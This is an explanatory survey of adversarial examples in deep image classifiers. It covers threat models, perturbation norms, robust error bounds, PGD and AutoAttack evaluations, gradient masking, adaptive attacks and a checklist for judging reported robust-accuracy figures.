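# Measuring adversarial vulnerability and robust generalisation in deep networks

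## Adversarial inputs and what a measurement of them estimates

An adversarial input, often called an "adversarial example" in the literature, is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. Often it is an ordinary input with a small change, such as a photograph in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. Deep networks, which are models built from many layers of simple functions, can classify ordinary images very accurately and still misclassify nearly all of them after changes that people hardly notice. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such inputs. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, where attackers have an obvious motive, but most of the standard definitions come from work on image classifiers.

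### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. The image's correct label is y. The network turns x into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier geometrically, as dividing the space of all possible inputs into regions that each have one label and meet at the decision boundary. An adversarial input lies just across that boundary from an ordinary one.

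A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad a prediction is, where θ is the network's weights. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss using the gradient, a list of the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculation works for pixels, so anyone who has the network can compute which pixels to lighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest. An attack can therefore raise the loss by adjusting pixels with the same method that training uses to adjust weights.

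### The first findings

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attack could only add keywords, because adding content to a PDF is easy but deleting it tends to corrupt the file. It chose which keywords to add by following the gradient of the detector's score. One detector was a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past it.

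Neural networks looked much safer in the same experiment, mainly because the search for evasive inputs stalled. Far from the decision boundary, the gradient of their score was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, evasion became much more frequent.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the founding result for image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their valid range. The search succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random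 noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

The changes also carried over between networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes computed against one network, enlarged to an average of 0.1 per pixel, gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

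In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability mainly to the linear nature of the networks, whereas earlier guesses had involved nonlinearity and overfitting. In a linear model with many inputs, a directed change can have a much larger effect than a random one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and all the weights have the same size m. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by nεm. Random movements of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only √n·εm. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has n = 3,072, so the directed change has about 55 times the effect. Real networks are not linear, so this is a sketch, but it fits the contrast seen in the MNIST experiment.

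### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. A robustness figure has no definite meaning without a threat model.

The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes error-generic attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from error-specific attacks, which aim for a particular one. An attack that achieves the specific goal also achieves the generic one, so the generic goal is easier to achieve and makes a stricter test of the model.

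Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. At the other, a black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either work from the model's outputs or attack a substitute network and rely on the result transferring. The attacker's knowledge can greatly affect the measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a seven-step attack against a network they had trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used gradients from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when it used gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

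Keeping a model secret does not necessarily protect it. In the PDF experiments, an attacker who trained a substitute on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target detector, did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the detector. A high black-box score may be due to a poor substitute, which is a good reason to prefer white-box tests when measuring the model's own vulnerability.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

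The permitted change needs a measure of size. For images the usual measures are the ℓp norms. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, then

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The limiting case p = ∞ gives the largest single change. The so-called ℓ0 norm, strictly speaking not a norm, counts the values that change at all. Take an image of four pixels and the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

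| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line length | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 |

The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the stated norm. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.

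A budget in one norm does not translate into a budget in another, because each can permit changes that the other forbids. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

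The budget must also be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. They therefore distrust an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since that report used only a weak one-step attack.

### Robust error and its two bounds

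With a norm and a budget in place, the robust error of a classifier f is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The bold 1 is the 0/1 error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its maximum over δ is 1 if even one permitted change causes a mistake. E averages this maximum over inputs drawn from the distribution D. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the same quantity as the probability that the permitted set around x contains a misclassified point. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Leaving the input unchanged is always permitted, so ordinary mistakes also count, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

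A measurement of this quantity can be wrong for two reasons. First, a test set is only a sample from D. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the estimate may be too high or too low. Second, nobody can normally compute the maximum, and the standard error does not include the error this introduces.

The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a building block of many networks, which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If one fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear and the problem becomes easy. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ patterns. It also proves that verifying even simple properties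 of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

Exact answers exist for some networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found adversarial inputs for 4.38% of the test images on an MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and proved that the remaining images had none within that budget. Much of their method's speed comes from avoiding case-splitting for the large share of units that stay on or stay off throughout a small budget. Croce and colleagues note that exact methods still do not scale to large networks.

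Elsewhere, researchers have to approach the true figure from two sides. An attack is a search for a harmful δ. When it finds one, the matter is settled for that image. When it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on the test set. Proof methods work from below. They count only the images for which they can rule out every harmful change, and some robust images escape them:

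certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Mądry and colleagues' results for a single MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 show how loose the upper bound can be. Accuracy was 95.6% under a one-step attack, 93.2% under an attack with forty smaller steps, and 89.3% under one with a hundred steps and 20 random restarts. It fell only because the search improved. The flat gradients in the PDF study loosened the bound even more.

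### Adversarial training

The formula for robust error also suggests a way to train. Mądry and colleagues replace the 0/1 error, which has no useful gradient, with the loss, and look for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. For each batch of training images, an attack searches within the budget for changes that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. On CIFAR-10 the attack took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, in units of 1/255. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because ReLU networks are not differentiable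 everywhere and the search finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training minimises what Tjeng and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the inner search may miss the worst change. Training can fail as a result. At large budgets, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of changes it produced and showed no robustness to a multi-step attack. To defend their own multi-step search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

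Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images. A CIFAR-10 network of this design reaches 95.2% on these images after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the study. Later methods improved on both of the adversarially trained network's figures. However, *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, still finds a substantial loss of accuracy on unmodified images, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

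### Vulnerability and carry-over

Robust error measures how vulnerable a model is for one distribution of inputs and one threat model. Whether robustness achieved in training will hold for new data and new attacks is a separate question. It may not hold even for new data from the same source. Under attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained by Schmidt and colleagues classified all of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images.

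The measured robustness of the adversarially trained MNIST network depends heavily on the attack. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 that it was trained for, the best attack known by 2018 still left it with 88.79% accuracy. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured the same defence under ℓ2 and ℓ0 and found that the changes needed to fool it were as small as for undefended networks.

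A plausible explanation is that most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white. Schott and colleagues found that simply rounding each pixel to black or white gives comparable ℓ∞ robustness. A black pixel that moves from 0 to 0.3 rounds back to 0, so rounding removes the perturbation. An ℓ0 or ℓ2 attacker can instead move a few pixels all the way from black to white, which rounding does not undo.

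Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network against ℓ2 changes and reported considerable resistance. Their finding carries less weight because it rested on a gradient-based search that failed, and a failed search gives only an upper bound on resistance. Schott and colleagues included attacks that need no gradients, and these found the small changes that the earlier search had missed.

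## Measuring accuracy under a bounded attack

Researchers estimate a model's robust accuracy by attacking every image in the test set and counting those the model still classifies correctly. This count is only an upper bound. A weak or broken attack also produces a high score, so the score alone does not show whether the model is robust or the attack failed. Researchers usually combine several attacks that fail for different reasons, then look for signs that the attacks went wrong.

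### Projected gradient descent

The basic search is projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set it out for any norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε it runs like this:

1. Shift each pixel of the original image x by a random amount between −ε and ε. The result is the starting point.
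2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. A pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to that limit, and a value outside the valid range for pixels returns to the edge of the range.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a set number of times, for example 100.
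5. Start again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive each time, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection reduces it to 108.

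Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, because steepest ascent moves every pixel by the full step size, however small its gradient. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change exceeds the limit, the projection shrinks it without changing its direction. For example, a change of length 0.8 under a limit of 0.5 has every entry scaled to 62.5% of its size.

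An image counts as robust only if the model classifies the original correctly and every restart of the attack fails. The attack should also keep the most harmful image it finds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that grades attacks, reports that many implementations return only the last image, which may not be the most harmful.

PGD takes little compute and often works well, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many inflated robustness scores to two of its components, one of which is the fixed step size. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and those did not lead to better final results. A run of 1,000 steps can therefore be hardly stronger than a run of 100, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's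 strength.

The other component is the cross-entropy loss. If a two-class network gives an image a score of 3 for the correct class and 1 for the wrong one, softmax assigns the correct class a probability of about 0.88, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

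Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the network's scores by a constant left its decisions unchanged but made PGD far more effective.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's replacement for hand-tuned PGD, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross a pixel's whole permitted range. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving the step, it resumes from the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80,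 87, 93 and 99, so APGD searches broadly at first and refines later.

The first attack in the set is APGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It is PGD with a better step size, and it was the most effective attack in the set against randomised defences.

The second is APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to resist rescaling. Logits are the scores before softmax. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

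$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

An image with scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the correct class has the 5, gets −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 still gives −0.5, so the rescaling that defeats cross-entropy has no effect. The value rises to zero at the decision boundary and is positive for a misclassified image. AutoAttack runs a targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the targeted version beat the untargeted loss on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 percentage points.

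FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses the decision boundary, rather than raising a loss within the budget. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget. FAB needs gradients of the scores but still works on some models where PGD gets stuck.

The fourth attack in AutoAttack, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Faulty gradients cannot affect it, so it serves as a check on the other three attacks.

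Changing the loss seems to have strengthened the attack more than automating the step size did. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the PGD variant that was most often strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD, which sets its step size automatically, reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53% respectively.

### Why all four must fail

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, because one harmful change, whichever attack finds it, is enough to show that it isn't. Averaging the attacks' results would measure something different, and Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

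Five networks from Croce and Hein's tests show how much this rule can matter. The table labels each network by the first author of the paper that proposed it. The middle columns give percentage accuracy under each attack.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
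| Zhang, MNIST | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracy on Carmon's network, which used adversarial training with extra data. On Pang's network, accuracy was 89.48% under the attack with cross-entropy loss but 0% under the attack with DLR loss. FAB failed on every image that Xiao's network classified correctly, while the random search attack reduced that network's accuracy to 20.44%. Combining the attacks reduced it further, to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

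Zhang's MNIST network also has a proved lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. Such a narrow range is rare, and it exists here because the network was trained for provable guarantees from the start.

### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. They tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, on the full test set, or on 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. They used the same settings throughout and the budgets from the original papers.

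The new score was lower than the published one for 48 of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the two scores differed by 0.03 points, and the published score came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

No single attack in the ensemble would have been reliable alone. On the model where it did worst, cross-entropy APGD left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for APGD with the DLR loss. APGD with DLR also found a lower accuracy than the published figure on 45 of the 49 models. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was usually the strongest.

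Randomised defences needed a modified procedure because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. Measured accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

The study shows that most of the original evaluations were too weak. It shows less about how far AutoAttack's own scores exceed the true robust accuracy, because almost none of these models has a known lower bound for comparison. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

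### RobustBench's rules

The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at fixed budgets. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. If a model's developers have run AutoAttack but haven't supplied a copy, the site will list the model temporarily and mark the result as unverified.

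RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have generally nonzero gradients with respect to the input, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Designs that break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works reliably across them. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they would lift them if a reliable test appeared. A model's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence against it, but its authors have to supply their own convincing test.

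The site also lists the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved, so outside researchers can correct an entry. A warning appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. The Xiao network in the table above prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had already removed most of the original overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the accuracy after the extra restarts.

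In the RobustBench snapshot that Croce and colleagues published, the leading CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ attacks, from March 2021, had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% ordinary accuracy, and used extra training data. The best entries all refined adversarial training with PGD. In Croce and Hein's early ImageNet tests, from 2020, an adversarially trained network with 63.4% ordinary accuracy had 27.6% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 4/255. RobustBench adds entries continually, so these figures are historical, and any claim about the current leader needs to come from the site and include the date.

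### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients misdirect an attack, making the model look more robust than it is. The rescaled scores described earlier are one cause. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design causes gradient masking, identified three mechanisms, and developed a way around each.

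Some defences contain a step that gives no useful gradient. For example, a filter may round pixel values before they reach the network. A small change in the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the defence normally to get its prediction but replaces the step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If the filter barely alters the image, the stand-in can simply be "output equals input". The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial inputs.

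Other defences randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A third group cleans the image through a long inner optimisation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues attack these defences by rewriting the problem in new variables so that the attack doesn't have to differentiate through the optimisation.

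They also list five symptoms that suggest masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks. A multi-step search can do everything a single step can, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy does not fall to zero when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who may replace the whole image can always cause an error.
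- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial inputs where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each symptom is a case of a search doing worse than it logically should. The symptoms are good grounds for rejecting a score, but their absence is weak evidence for accepting it, since every attack in a test may fail together. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover all cases, but it still became common to treat a clean result as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit for defences that inject random noise, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They argue that the five symptoms do not fit every case of masking and so cannot settle whether a defence relies on it.

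Another useful check is to run the attack with more steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the search was incomplete and the reported figure is too high, whether or not the gradients are at fault. This happened with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that the search was complete, because PGD with a fixed step size can level off well below the highest loss.

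### From standard attacks to adaptive ones

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Two studies established why standard attacks are not enough.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using the threat model from each original paper. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, not counting any adversarial training added to the defence, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and they had already tested it for all five symptoms of masked gradients.

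By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether those tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each because it illustrated a distinct idea. They fixed the selection before attacking and reported every result. All 13 were substantially less accurate under attack than their papers had claimed, and most were no better than an undefended baseline. The original authors acknowledged the attacks in every case but one, where they had not replied.

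Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques for this. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, and wrote a loss function to target that part. They found that authors often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Another common fault was using complicated attacks with many loss terms, which are hard to optimise and debug. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

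Some evaluations failed because their loss function was a bad proxy for misclassification. A better search could not have fixed them, since even a perfect optimiser would have reached the highest loss without making the model misclassify the input. The solution is a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack.

Xiao's network, one of the 13, shows why the defence's mechanism matters. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which units are among the k largest, and the prediction changes abruptly. The designers intended this to destroy the gradient. An attacker who knows that has good reason to try methods that do not use the gradient, and in Croce and colleagues' follow-up, the random restarts of Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy.

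Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. This limits what AutoAttack can do, but standard tests and adaptive attacks complement each other. A standard test should come first because it is easy to run, repeatable and hard to tune in a defender's favour. If a defence with an unusual component passes, somebody still needs to design an attack that specifically targets that component.

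Gradient masking still occurs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature synthesis by an independent researcher, cites 2025 work on two popular methods. Talluri reports that the robustness of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input, collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. Talluri also reports that TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. These reports are second-hand, and the synthesis is sometimes inexact. For example, Talluri writes that Croce and Hein found drops above 10 points "in most cases", but the count was 13 of 49.

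### Grading the attack

An evaluation's result also depends on the attack's code. The *AttackBench* study tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, taking the code from six software libraries and the attacks' authors. Each implementation was allowed the same 2,000 passes through the model per image, with each prediction and each gradient computation counting as one pass.

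For every image, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest successful change that each attack found. These sizes give a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, as the next section explains in full. Taking the smallest change found by any attack in the pool, image by image, gives a reference curve for a combined best attack a*. The optimality index of an attack a is then

$$\xi(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A(a)}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A(a^*)}.$$

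Here ρ(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and A is the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. If an attack finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀, accuracy stays at ρ(0), so its area is ρ(0)ε₀ and its index is 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image has an index of 1.

For example, suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes found by any attack in the pool have sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4, and the area under the reference curve is the average size, 0.25. If one attack needs changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, sizes above ε₀ count as 0.4, so its area is 0.275 and its index is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or about 0.83. *AttackBench* averages an attack's index over several models and states this overall grade as a percentage.

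An attack's grade is relative to the pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses the same weakness, the reference curve is too high, and an attack can score close to 100% while being far from the true worst case. The index helps in choosing between attacks, but it does not guarantee that a model's measured robust accuracy is close to its true robust accuracy.

Within those limits, APGD reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but no attack reached 100% in any of the rankings, which supports using several attacks together. The same algorithm's score could vary widely between libraries. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART restarts the search five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowance before the search reached small budgets. The gap would presumably shrink with a larger allowance. On ImageNet under ℓ∞,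 the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss and the other used DLR, so the choice of loss mattered here as well.

Cinà and colleagues also recorded how often each attack succeeded with no limit on the size of the change. A correct attack should always succeed eventually, but one library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images. Failure without a limit can therefore come from masked gradients or from bad code, and readers should suspect both. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to audit an attack's implementation before relying on its results.

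Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the index to build attack ensembles. They object that AutoAttack reports accuracy at a single budget, although the ranking of models can depend on the budget, and that it does not show how much a wider set of attacks would lower the score. Their method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra passes for an attack, raises the index most per additional pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because running them for longer rarely helps.

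The ensembles were tested on 13 models that had played no part in the selection. With 4,000 passes, the ℓ2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13. Under ℓ∞, the best count was 10 of 13. The results suggest some room for improvement over AutoAttack's four attacks on many models, but they don't guarantee anything about attacks outside the pool.

### What the path of an attack reveals

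PGD produces a whole series of images, and most evaluations look only at the outcome. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the full series to find out whether it says more about a model. The study used a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and trained it in three ways. Accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts was as follows:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
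|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then tracked the loss on 3,000 correctly classified images per network during a single run of the attack. The average loss rose in much the same way for both adversarially trained networks and ended only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones, since the two networks differ by about 60 points at ε = 0.2. The evidence for this is thin because the published curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks differ by 2.3 points and similar curves are expected.

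Durgule measured how closely the gradient's direction agreed from one step to the next, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, which was more robust at the larger budget. A network apparently does not need steady gradients to score well under PGD. However, the unsteady gradients could mean that PGD overestimates the second network's robustness, and the study did not run AutoAttack or a black-box attack, which might have ruled this out.

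The step at which each image was first misclassified gave the clearest separation. This partly follows from the definition, because the share of images that stay correctly classified at every step is very nearly the accuracy under attack.

A recorded path can show that a search has obviously stalled, for instance because the loss never rises or the gradients are exactly zero, but even a smooth climb does not prove that the search found the worst permitted change. This study also does not show how well such records detect masking in general, because none of its networks was known to have it.

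### A checklist for a reported robust accuracy

Before accepting a figure, a reader can check the following:

- The report states the norm, the budget, the scale of the pixel values, the attacker's knowledge and the number of test images.
- The test includes AutoAttack or something at least as strong, and counts an image as robust only if every attack and every restart failed.
- The attack code works: with an unlimited budget it brings accuracy to zero, and it does well against other models whose robustness is already known.
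- More steps and more restarts barely change the score.
- No black-box, one-step or random search finds errors that the main attack missed.
- If the model uses randomness, steps without a usable gradient or an inner optimisation, somebody has designed an attack for that component and described the attempts that failed as well as the one that worked.
- The network and the code are available, so that others can try to lower the number.

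## Measuring the distance to the nearest error

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget depends only on whether the attack succeeded on each image. At a budget of 8/255, an image the model misclassifies after a change of 1/255 counts the same as one it misclassifies only after a change of 7/255. Researchers can capture this difference by measuring the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. These distances give the robust accuracy at every budget, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance.

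The minimal adversarial distance of an image x with correct label y is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\},$$

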